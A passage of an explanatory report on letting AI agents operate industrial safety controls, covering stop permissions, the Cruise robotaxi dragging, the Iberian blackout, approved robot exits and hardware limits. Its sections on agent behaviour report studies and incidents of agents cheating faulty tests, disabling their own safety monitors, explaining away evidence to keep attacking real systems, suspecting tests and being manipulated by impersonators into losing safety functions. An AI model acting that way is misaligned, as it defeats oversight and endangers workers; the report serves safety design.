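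In the newer German survey, 72% of respondents said "intelligent safeguards" would help, more than chose any other measure. The examples included cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. But the survey recorded what safety specialists wanted and did not test whether such devices reduce injuries. Many defeated safeguards can be detected without AI. For example, a controller can raise an alarm if a guard switch still reports "closed" when the machine's routine requires someone to open the guard.

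Human error alone does not show that an AI agent would do better. The F-16 system follows fixed rules, detects one danger and responds with one type of manoeuvre, and engineers could test it extensively before pilots relied on it. Its success is evidence for narrow automatic protection, but only weak evidence of how an agent would choose among trips, resets and bypasses.

An agent might have helped at Bayer without any control over the interlocks. Laboratory samples taken before the explosion showed up to eight times the permitted concentration of methomyl in the liquid leaving the centrifuges, but the staff starting up the unit did not review the results. An agent could have connected those results with the cold vessel and warned the crew, although a tired crew might have ignored one more warning.

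Giving the same agent permission to bypass interlocks could have repeated the operators' mistake. If it had learned from the plant's past start-ups, its data would have included cases in which people bypassed the temperature interlock and nothing went wrong, so it might reasonably have treated the bypass as part of a normal start-up. The supervisors' open logins could also have given an agent the same access that they gave the operators. The temperature interlock could have kept the feed valve shut using only a temperature reading, without any data from past start-ups, if the crew had not been able to bypass it so easily.

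## When stopping causes harm

A one-way permission, which lets an AI agent stop equipment but not restart it, rests on the assumption that an unnecessary stop reduces production but injures nobody. This is nearly always true when the agent closes the mixer's feed valve. It holds less often when the agent stops the blades, because some reactions need stirring to stay safe, and it is false for equipment that controls a hazard only while it runs.

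### Why the safe state depends on the process

The simplest reason cutting the power can be dangerous is that a raised load can fall. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power fails, unless a battery takes over. Many cranes have a brake that springs shut when the power fails and holds the load up, but if the load is hanging over a walkway, lowering it to the ground is safer.

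A legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a program cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot can instead sit down under control, but this takes longer and needs power, free space and a working balance system. If the robot's leg is crushing someone's hand, however, cutting the power at once may be better. The safe state therefore depends on where people are as well as on the machine.

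Suppose the reaction in the mixer gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. Stopping the cooling pump lets the temperature rise, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. The right way to stop is to shut off the feed and keep the cooling on, usually with the blades turning. If the blades stop while the feed continues, unreacted liquid can collect in a layer that mixes in all at once when someone restarts the blades.

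Fans in a coal mine dilute methane, which can explode once it makes up about 5% of the air. If methane seeped into a 10,000 m³ section at 0.1 m³ a second with the fans off, it would reach an average of 5% in about 83 minutes, and sooner near the source. An AI agent that stopped a fan because of a suspicious vibration might prevent damage to the bearing but endanger the miners.

A saw or a conveyor is dangerous because it moves, so stopping it removes most of the danger. A cooling pump or a mine fan controls a danger that exists whether or not it runs, so stopping one can cause harm. For other equipment, the effect of stopping depends on what it is doing at the time. A robot arm at rest is harmless when its gripper is empty, but not when it is holding a drum over someone's head.

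### The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved

A driverless car has no single safe state after a collision. If it stays in its lane, another car may hit it or it may block an ambulance, so pulling over is often sensible. Cruise had programmed its driverless taxis to do this in some circumstances. On 2 October 2023, one pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman in a crosswalk, and she landed in the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and came to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres)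 at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Several errors led to the second movement. The software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and braked only because something was in the road ahead. Its collision detector then registered a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. A mapping error also helped to start the movement, even though the taxi was already in the kerbside lane. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

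The taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). It stopped earlier because her body obstructed it and made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late to approve or forbid the manoeuvre. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one of them saw that the car was already pulling over.

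Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least a remote operator's permission to move again, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian at that spot. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash, and the risk need not be the lowest available. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have investigated before driving on.

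Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing note of the U.S. road safety regulator's investigation, reports Cruise's statement that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. According to the note, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which were collisions. Millions of miles of driving had therefore provided almost no evidence about what the software would do with a person under the car.

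The accident partly supports the one-way permission. The taxi should have braked when the woman entered its lane, which would have avoided hitting her. It then dragged her because, after stopping, it moved again without a person's approval, which a one-way permission would forbid. But a rule that a car must always stay where it first stops would be dangerous on a railway crossing, so someone has to decide beforehand when the car may move again and what evidence it needs.

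### How protective trips fed the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of protective trips blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The trips were conventional, and most were made by devices that disconnect equipment when the voltage gets too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel found no single cause, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing that accompanied the panel's final report.

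Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs it holds the voltage down. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage rises at the remaining plants, and the next one may trip, continuing the cascade.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes of oscillation on the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this pushed the voltage up. From 12:32:00 the voltage rose again as large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more.

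| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and cut off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnected |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France tripped |
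| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout was complete |

The three groups of trips at the start removed 2,010 MW of generation in about 21 seconds. By the end, Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The combined loss was nearly 16 times the generation lost in those first trips.

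Each trip was meant to protect equipment at one site, but some came too early. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly, without allowing time for the voltage to fall again. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

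The grid's own emergency protection also worked as designed and failed to help. As the frequency fell, automatic schemes cut off customers, which is the right response to too little generation. But customers' demand also helps hold the voltage down, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such load shedding can make overvoltage worse. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored that review and have an interest in how people explain the blackout, but the point about load shedding follows from the physics.

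The panel recommended automating Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had been switching them by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, with no time to connect the rest. The panel also recommended checking every plant's trip settings and requiring small solar installations to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. In this situation, the safe automatic action was to keep plants running and absorb more reactive power.

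Overvoltage was also a danger outside Spain. ENTSO-E (2026) reported that North Macedonia had a blackout three weeks later, after its grid ran above the 420 kV limit and all the transformers between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped.

The main lesson for AI is that mistaken shutdowns are more dangerous when they happen together. Suppose 100 solar farms of 50 MW each have an AI that can only disconnect them, and each AI wrongly does so in 1 of every 1,000 voltage disturbances. If their errors are independent, the grid loses an average of 5 MW per disturbance, and operators will hardly notice. If all the farms run the same model and make the same mistake, the average is still 5 MW, but the grid loses 5,000 MW at once in 1 of every 1,000 disturbances. Testing the AI at one farm would not show whether the errors are independent or shared.

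### Shutdowns, restarts and the accidents between them

Every unnecessary stop also requires a restart, which can fail. After the 2025 Iberian blackout, power returned to all of Portugal in about 12 hours, but parts of Spain waited 16. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several Spanish regions, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Solar generation that operators could neither see nor control added to the difficulty.

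When a process plant shuts down abruptly, a liquid that flows when hot may solidify in a pipe, and a half-finished reaction may continue in a vessel without stirring. Metal contracts when it cools quickly, so tight joints may leak. During the restart, people open valves by hand, temperatures and flows are outside their usual ranges, and alarms meant for steady running may sound constantly. Interlocks that require normal conditions obstruct the restart, which tempts crews to bypass them.

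The Bayer explosion in West Virginia happened during a restart after a planned shutdown. An unplanned shutdown can be worse, because nobody has drained the vessels or prepared the crew.

Restart accidents could cancel much of the benefit of an AI stop. The AI in the earlier example stopped the mixer falsely about 5.3 times a year and prevented 0.00072 unanswered pressure rises a year. If 1 restart in 10,000 led to an equally serious accident, those false stops would cause 0.00053 accidents a year and cancel about three quarters of the benefit. At 1 in 7,300, they would cancel all of it. A mixer that can restart after a quick inspection probably has a much lower rate of accidents per restart than this, while a refinery unit that takes days to restart might not.

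### An agent that reboots a running process

An experiment at KTH, a university in Stockholm, shows how an agent can learn when to interrupt a process without learning whether an interruption is safe. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained agents to defend a small industrial network against hackers. The network had three supervisory computers and two controllers, each running a water tank. The computers, controllers and tanks were all software imitations of real equipment.

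Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets: one for traffic between the network's sections, three for traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two for traffic between each controller and the supervisory section. The agent never sees the attacker, so it has to infer from these counts how far an intrusion has got.

It can then do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once. Here, "reset" means rebooting a component and giving it a new network address and passwords to shut out an intruder, not clearing a trip. The reboot can briefly disrupt the process, and the component then resumes work without anyone's approval. A one-way permission would not allow this command, because it both stops and restarts the process.

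To learn how attacks change the traffic, the researchers recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods, or about 14 days. They trained the agents in a simulation based on the recordings, then ran each agent on the imitation network 20 times against each of three types of attacker. One headed straight for the tanks, one explored first and one changed its route in response to the defence.

The best agent kept 500 running guesses about the state of the network and updated them with each new set of counts. It did better than agents given only the latest counts or the latest four sets, and came close to an ideal agent with complete information. In the simulation, it also beat a simple rule that resets a component once the expected damage outweighs the loss from resetting it. It did somewhat worse on the imitation network than in the simulation, as the researchers had expected. The agent updates its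 guesses with a model of the attacker's behavior, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, and a real attacker would not supply one.

The researchers chose the penalties used to score these results. A tampered tank adds 10 points per period, an intruder who has learned to control the tanks from a computer adds 3.5, and resetting a tank adds 3. With those penalties, the simple rule would reset a tank as soon as the estimated chance of tampering exceeded 30%.

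The penalty for an interruption is 3 points whatever the tank is doing. The model describes a tank only as working or corrupted, so it cannot distinguish an idle tank from one that would overflow if its controller rebooted. Suppose an interruption at that moment deserved a penalty of 50 points. With that penalty, the simple rule would never reset the tank, because even when tampering is certain, it loses only 10 points per period. The agent trained with the 3-point penalty might reset it anyway.

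Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on industrial equipment. Their study is good evidence that an agent can infer an intrusion from very little data, but it provides no evidence that the same agent could be trusted to interrupt the mixer. A reboot might stop the blades, the cooling and the operators' display in the middle of a reaction. Doing nothing is also risky, because an intruder who controls the mixer could stop all three deliberately.

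### Approved exits for each phase of a task

Engineers can make AI stops safer by deciding in advance how each phase of a task may end. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes "approved exit states" for industrial robots whose permission to act is withdrawn partway through a movement. These are needed because a physical action cannot simply be undone, and stopping it midway can create new risks.

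Suppose a robot arm picks up an open drum of powder with a vacuum gripper, carries it across a walkway and tips the powder into the mixer. The right way to stop the arm changes three times in about a minute.

| Phase | What cutting all power could do | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the drum | Little, if brakes hold the arm | Stop the arm and remove its power |
| Grip the drum | Leave the drum half held | Release it while the pallet still carries its weight, then stop |
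| Carry it over the walkway | Drop the drum as the vacuum fails | Halt and keep holding, or lower the drum onto a marked stand |
| Tip the powder into the mixer | Leave the powder pouring | Turn the drum upright, then halt and keep holding |

When the AI requests a stop, a conventional controller works out the phase from the arm's position and a pressure switch in the gripper, then carries out the exit that engineers have approved for that phase. While the arm is carrying the drum, the AI may choose between holding it and lowering it, but a scanner blocks lowering if someone is near the stand. The AI cannot choose any other action, such as putting the drum on a passing truck.

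The reason for the stop can also affect the choice. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a supervisor revokes the agent's permission while the arm is working normally, the arm can take a few seconds to lower the drum. If a worker steps into its path, the arm must halt at once. The red button must still work in every phase, so the gripper must keep its hold when the power goes off, for example with a vacuum reserve or a mechanical latch.

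Gill-Lakhowal mentions three things that may already define some suitable exits at some plants: PackML (a common set of operating states for packaging machines), ISA-88 (a standard for batch processes), and the positions valves take when they lose power. Engineers need to check that these exits cover every phase. They should also record who approved each exit and how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the motors. If that takes 0.3 seconds and the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the drum travels 30 centimetres before the exit begins.

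Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's actions with the approved plan. Random interruptions alone can miss short phases. If the whole task takes 60 seconds and the gripper takes half a second to take the drum's weight, 100 random interruptions have a 43% chance of all missing that half second. Testers should therefore also interrupt each phase a set number of times.

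Software can still use an approved exit in the wrong situation. This caused the Cruise accident, where the software pulled the car over, an exit that engineers had chosen in advance. The signals that identify the phase therefore have to be reliable, and preferably independent of the AI. The controller also needs a default for when those signals conflict. Holding still and calling a person is a good default for the robot arm, but a legged robot with a failing battery cannot hold still for long.

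The method also works better for a fixed task than for an agent that plans its own movements. A task with four phases and three possible reasons for stopping has 12 cases, which engineers can analyse in a few days. An agent that invents a new sequence of movements creates phases that nobody has analysed. Such an agent would have to build its plans from movements that already have approved exits, which would rule out some useful plans.

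Exits that are safe one at a time can also be dangerous when taken simultaneously, as the solar farms' disconnections were. Someone has to examine what happens if every robot, vessel or power plant on a site takes its exit at once. On a grid, a solar farm's approved exit might be to stay connected for a set time while absorbing as much reactive power as it can, and to disconnect only if the voltage remains too high.

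### Where a one-way permission is sound

A one-way permission is sound for equipment that becomes less dangerous when it stops, whatever phase of operation it is in. Most conveyors, saws, presses and packaging machines qualify, as long as brakes or supports hold up anything that could fall. The mixer's feed valve usually qualifies too. The mixer's blades qualify only if the batch can safely sit unstirred, or if fixed logic shuts the feed and keeps the cooling on whenever the AI stops them. Even then, the reaction may need monitoring, but that risk is better than leaving a worker's arm caught in the shaft.

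Permission simply to stop the equipment is unsound for cooling pumps, mine fans, legged robots near people, vehicles in traffic and power plants that support a grid. For these, an AI could be allowed to request one of several approved procedures for reaching a safe state, with conventional logic checking that the procedure suits the current phase of operation. If many sites use the same AI, the grid operator or another body that can see all of them also needs to limit how much can disconnect at once. Where nobody has worked out these procedures, the AI should raise an alarm and leave the equipment running under its ordinary protection.

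## How AI agents have behaved when given safety controls

The closest anyone has come to testing an AI agent on a safety control is a fictional scenario in Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which a model could cancel an emergency alert for a person in danger. The researchers cautioned that they had contrived the scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, notes that models from several companies sometimes chose seriously harmful actions across the study's fictional ethical dilemmas.

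A scene like this can show that a harmful choice is possible, but not how often an agent running the mixer would silence a real alarm. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI from science fiction. Routine overnight pressure readings would contain few cues for such a story, although an emergency might contain some.

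Newer Claude models do much better on the follow-up's tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%. But those tests cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. None involves an alarm or a safety control, so the score cannot be compared with results from the emergency-alert scenario.

How Anthropic reached that result matters more to a plant than the result itself. The researchers first trained an older model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for declining cut it to about 3%. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's conduct in a separate, broader audit. A vendor could train an agent to refuse every bypass request in a plant's acceptance test and still learn little about how it would respond to requests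 outside the test.

An agent that resets the mixer's pressure trip may have misread the pressure, or it may have knowingly broken a rule to meet a production target. Better sensors and displays can reduce misreadings, but they don't prevent an agent from knowingly breaking a rule. The evidence from simulated plants is mostly about misreadings.

### Errors in simulated chemical plants

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) put language-model agents in charge of handling faults in a simulated acetone plant. An agent could change control targets, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling. It could also ask to reset some latched interlocks once the reset conditions were met, but it could not bypass the plant's 11 protective functions or change their limits.

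Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models and some form of check on each action, only 5 to 8 scenarios ended that way. In four scenarios, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running, so 5 stops may be close to the best possible result. Some of the checks predicted each action's effect with a perfect copy of the simulated plant, which would not be available for a real plant.

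The type of check made a large difference to the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check and 7 when fixed rules verified that each action was based on real measurements, followed procedure and was within the agent's authority. When a second copy of the same model judged the actions instead, it had 15. Twenty scenarios are too few to prove that the second copy made things worse, but it evidently did not help. Vyas and Mercangöz note that the two copies may make the same errors.

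The study measured plant stops and lost money, so it shows whether agents kept production going but not whether they would keep a maintenance fitter safe. Fewer process upsets help safety indirectly, because the protective functions have to act less often.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* found that AI models avoided trips no better than generic alarm rules, and it also recorded the models' mistakes. Each of four model set-ups supervised the same simulated plant through 39 runs of 48 hours each. Doing nothing was the right response in 15 of those runs, because ordinary control would have kept the plant within its limits.

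| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Needless action in 15 runs | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic control only | 15 | 0 | – |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 | 0 | – |
| Generic alarm rules | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% |

The models were far better than the alarm rules at finding the cause of a problem, but worse at leaving the plant alone. They intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though they were told to show restraint and had an exact forecast of what would happen over the next six hours if they did nothing.

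Only one of those 40 interventions tripped the plant. GLM-5.2 mistook an ordinary variation in the feed for several simultaneous faults and made five changes in less than six hours. Each change was acceptable on its own, but together they set off a slow swing that drained a vessel until an interlock stopped the plant. In the other two trips, Sonnet 5 attributed a feed imbalance to a sticking valve, and GLM-5.2 replaced a correct diagnosis with a fault that did not exist.

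The models could also order a controlled shutdown, but no run ended in one. The interlocks stopped the plant in the three runs that went wrong. The instructions asked for confirmation before a shutdown, which may have discouraged the models from ordering one. Even so, a plant that lets an agent stop the mixer should not assume that the agent will do so when necessary.

One error came from how the designers presented the data. At first, the status summary gave the target for the product's composition but not how far the product was from it. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 took no action and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary stated the gap, Sonnet 5 corrected the problem. An agent on the mixer could likewise overlook a bypassed trip if its data did not mention the bypass.

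*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent connected to physical equipment, a commercial system that dries air for industrial dry rooms. Fixed rules check every setpoint change. The plant mostly runs in air so dry that its relative-humidity sensors become unreliable, and its operating rules give priority to the dew-point sensors. An agent needs this information to interpret the readings. But changing a setpoint is ordinary control, so this setup does not test how an agent would handle a safety function.

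### Agents that people try to mislead

The December 2025 joint guidance warned that attackers could manipulate AI into bypassing safety measures. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *NRT-Bench*, using a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents acted as the operating crew, including a senior operator with the final say and an independent safety adviser. Attackers sent them messages while posing as people such as managers, maintenance staff or equipment vendors. A run ended as soon as the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

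The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against crews built on four leading models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function. About a third of the sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Adding the same safety adviser or set of filters could protect one model but make another easier to defeat.

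This supports having two different models check each other, since a message that deceives one may not deceive the other. But the evidence is limited because the attackers did not adapt their messages to each new crew. An attacker who knew which two models guarded the mixer could keep trying until both were deceived.

The percentages describe deliberate attacks on a simplified plant, so they are not failure rates for ordinary operation. They also compare models only with one another, not with human crews, who can fall for false messages too. For the mixer, an agent with permission to reset a trip should not be able to do so based on a message alone. A claim that maintenance has finished needs evidence that the sender cannot create by writing a message, such as an empty lock board.

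### Robots that follow dangerous orders

Agents can also cause harm by doing what someone asks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot safety, describes SafeAgentBench, a test with 750 tasks and ten types of hazard. One instruction was to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on. The most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the tasks with an explicit hazard. According to the survey, many agents notice a hazard but fail to plan around it.

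*SafeMind* (2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, on 5,558 items, some of which required putting steps into a safe order. It similarly found that the models still made errors that compromised safety. Adding three safety checks to an agent's planning substantially improved its safety results, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The benchmark *EmbodiSafety* (2026) cites SafeLab, a comparable test for laboratory robots.

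SafeAgentBench and SafeMind both used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about the agents a plant could buy in late 2026. The type of error is still relevant, because an agent that rarely questioned instructions would probably have carried out the routine interlock bypass at Bayer's West Virginia plant if the crew had asked.

An agent that declined every unusual request might also decline to shut the feed valve in an emergency, so refusing more often would not fully solve the problem. Someone has to tell the agent which requests it must always obey, and a request to stop is the obvious candidate.

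### Agents that break rules they have read

The clearest evidence of rule-breaking comes from programming tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would face several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure.

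When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

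A similar shortcut exists on the mixer, whose pressure trip can be reset only while the reading is below the limit. An honest agent would report that the pressure is still too high, but one that treated the reading as just a condition to satisfy might force the reading below the limit. If the shift log then recorded a successful reset, the next agent to read it might copy the method.

No one knows whether this would happen in a plant. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid inserted the first cheat. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

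The experiments suggest some precautions. Agents that had seen the system accept a cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. A plant could therefore start each shift with a fresh agent and keep past bypasses out of the examples it reads. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

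Agents have also interfered with their own supervision outside experiments. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that the company had not determined whether they were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring. Two cases in software development are too few to show how often this happens, especially with industrial equipment. But whatever the motive, they are a reason to deny agents access to the settings of any system that monitors them.

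Motives are hard to establish even in a controlled test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to insert a stop request at any point in a recorded task and see whether the agent obeys. A second model labels the reasons an agent gives for carrying on, but according to the paper, these labels do not reveal the agent's motivation. A plant could use the same method to test whether the mixer's agent stops as reliably halfway through a batch as at the beginning, without having to establish the agent's motives.

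### Agents that explain away the evidence

Some failures are hard to classify as either mistakes or disobedience. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had favoured interpretations that let them continue. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Somewhat clearer evidence barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

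Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode.

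Something similar could happen when a plant commissions an agent. Engineers often test control software on a simulated process before connecting it to the real one. If an agent had spent weeks running a simulated mixer, and someone then connected it to the real one without updating its instructions, it might dismiss an odd pressure reading as a flaw in the simulation. Telling the agent clearly what it is connected to would help, but the Mythos 5 case suggests that a plant should not rely on the agent to notice when that information is wrong.

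Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models were carrying out a cyberattack exercise without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. None of the incidents involved industrial equipment.

According to the assessment, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. An operator who approves a bypass after reading only the agent's explanation could be misled in the same way as the first monitor.

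### Agents that suspect a test

Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

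AI models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

An agent that suspects it is being tested could make a plant's results misleading in either direction. It might follow every rule because it expects someone to be checking, or take a risk because it believes no real vessel is at stake. If a plant staged 300 requests to bypass the mixer's pressure trip and the agent refused them all, the result would support a claim that it would agree to at most 1 in 100 such requests, provided it behaves the same way in service. But if the agent recognised 288 of the requests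 as tests, and behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 12 are evidence of how it would behave in service. Twelve refusals can rule out only an agreement rate above about 22%, and the testers would not know which 12 requests to count.

That example is deliberately pessimistic, since an agent that suspects a test may still act as it normally would. A plant could reduce the problem by connecting the agent to live data and recording its proposed commands without carrying them out. Over a long trial, though, the agent might notice that its commands never took effect.

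### The missing record of injuries

None of these experiments and incident reports records an AI agent causing or preventing an industrial injury. The simulated plants had nobody in them, and the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI took place on computer systems. Cruise's driverless taxi did injure a pedestrian, but on a public road rather than in an industrial plant.

An agent's role in preventing or contributing to an injury would be easy to miss. If an agent stopped a mixer just before a worker reached the shaft, there would be no injury to report, and the stop might look like a false alarm. When an agent did contribute to an injury, investigators might attribute its commands to whoever was logged in if the plant kept no separate record of them.

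## How equipment can limit what an agent operates

An agent instructed never to reset the mixer's pressure trip may still do so if it misreads the pressure, acts on a forged message or copies a shortcut from the shift log. Nobody yet knows how often that would happen, so it is safer to use equipment that cannot carry out the agent's reset command. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents built on language models, treats a limit as real rather than advisory only if a component other than the agent makes the check and a controller enforces the result without relying on the agent to comply. Plants used devices that meet both conditions long before they used AI.

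### Leaving out the connection

The most reliable limit is to give the agent no connection to the control. If the reset for the mixer's pressure trip is a button on a local panel, wired straight to the trip relay, neither the agent nor an attacker who takes it over can press it. A fitter's padlock on the disconnect switch gives the same protection.

Wiring can also let an agent stop the mixer without letting it restart the mixer. In a conventional stop circuit, the motor runs only while current passes through several contacts in a row, such as those of the guard switch and the red button. An engineer can add another contact to the row and let the agent open it to stop the mixer. The agent cannot cancel a stop that came from elsewhere, because closing its own contact does nothing while any other contact is open. If the circuit also has a latching relay, the motor stays off after the agent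 closes its contact again, until a person resets the relay at the panel.

Equipment can limit an agent only if the agent has no other route to the safety controls. The pressure transmitter may accept settings over the network, or an engineer's laptop may temporarily connect the safety controller to the office network. Someone therefore has to trace every route when the plant installs the agent, and again after each change. Wiring also can't stop an agent from asking a person to press the button.

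### A key switch has to be in the right position

Engineers occasionally need to change a safety controller's program, so a plant cannot always leave that connection out. Some controllers have a switch for this purpose that needs a metal key, so an agent cannot turn it. In the "Run" position the controller rejects changes to its program, and in the "Program" position it accepts them.

The Triton malware attack of 2017 showed how a plant can lose the protection of a controller's key switch. CISA's security advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* explains that the malware could succeed only if the switch was in the Program position. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the security company Dragos, concludes that the attack would have failed with the key in Run. Dragos has a commercial interest in monitoring, but its conclusion agrees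 with the advisory.

The advisory repeats the manufacturer's advice to keep the controllers in locked cabinets and never leave them in Program mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends removing the key and storing it securely, and having an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in Program. These simple measures don't need AI. An agent could remind people about the key, but the alarm should not depend on the agent.

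A key in Run protects the program, but it may not block commands that engineers wrote the program to accept. If the mixer's safety program accepts a reset from the ordinary control system, an agent with access to that system might send one even with the key in Run. To prevent this, engineers have to leave the remote reset out of the program.

### Letting data out but not in

CISA and its partners prefer that data flow only out of the plant, and a data diode enforces this in hardware. One version uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can return.

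Software can imitate a diode's one-way flow, but less reliably. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that strictly enforcing this flow is difficult with one common method, which is based on an industrial messaging standard.

A diode also blocks commands only on its own cable. Plants that want to use an agent's results need another way to bring them back, and the simplest is to have an operator type them in. If the operator enters every recommendation without checking it, the agent controls the mixer almost as directly as it would through a cable.

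### NAMUR's verification of request

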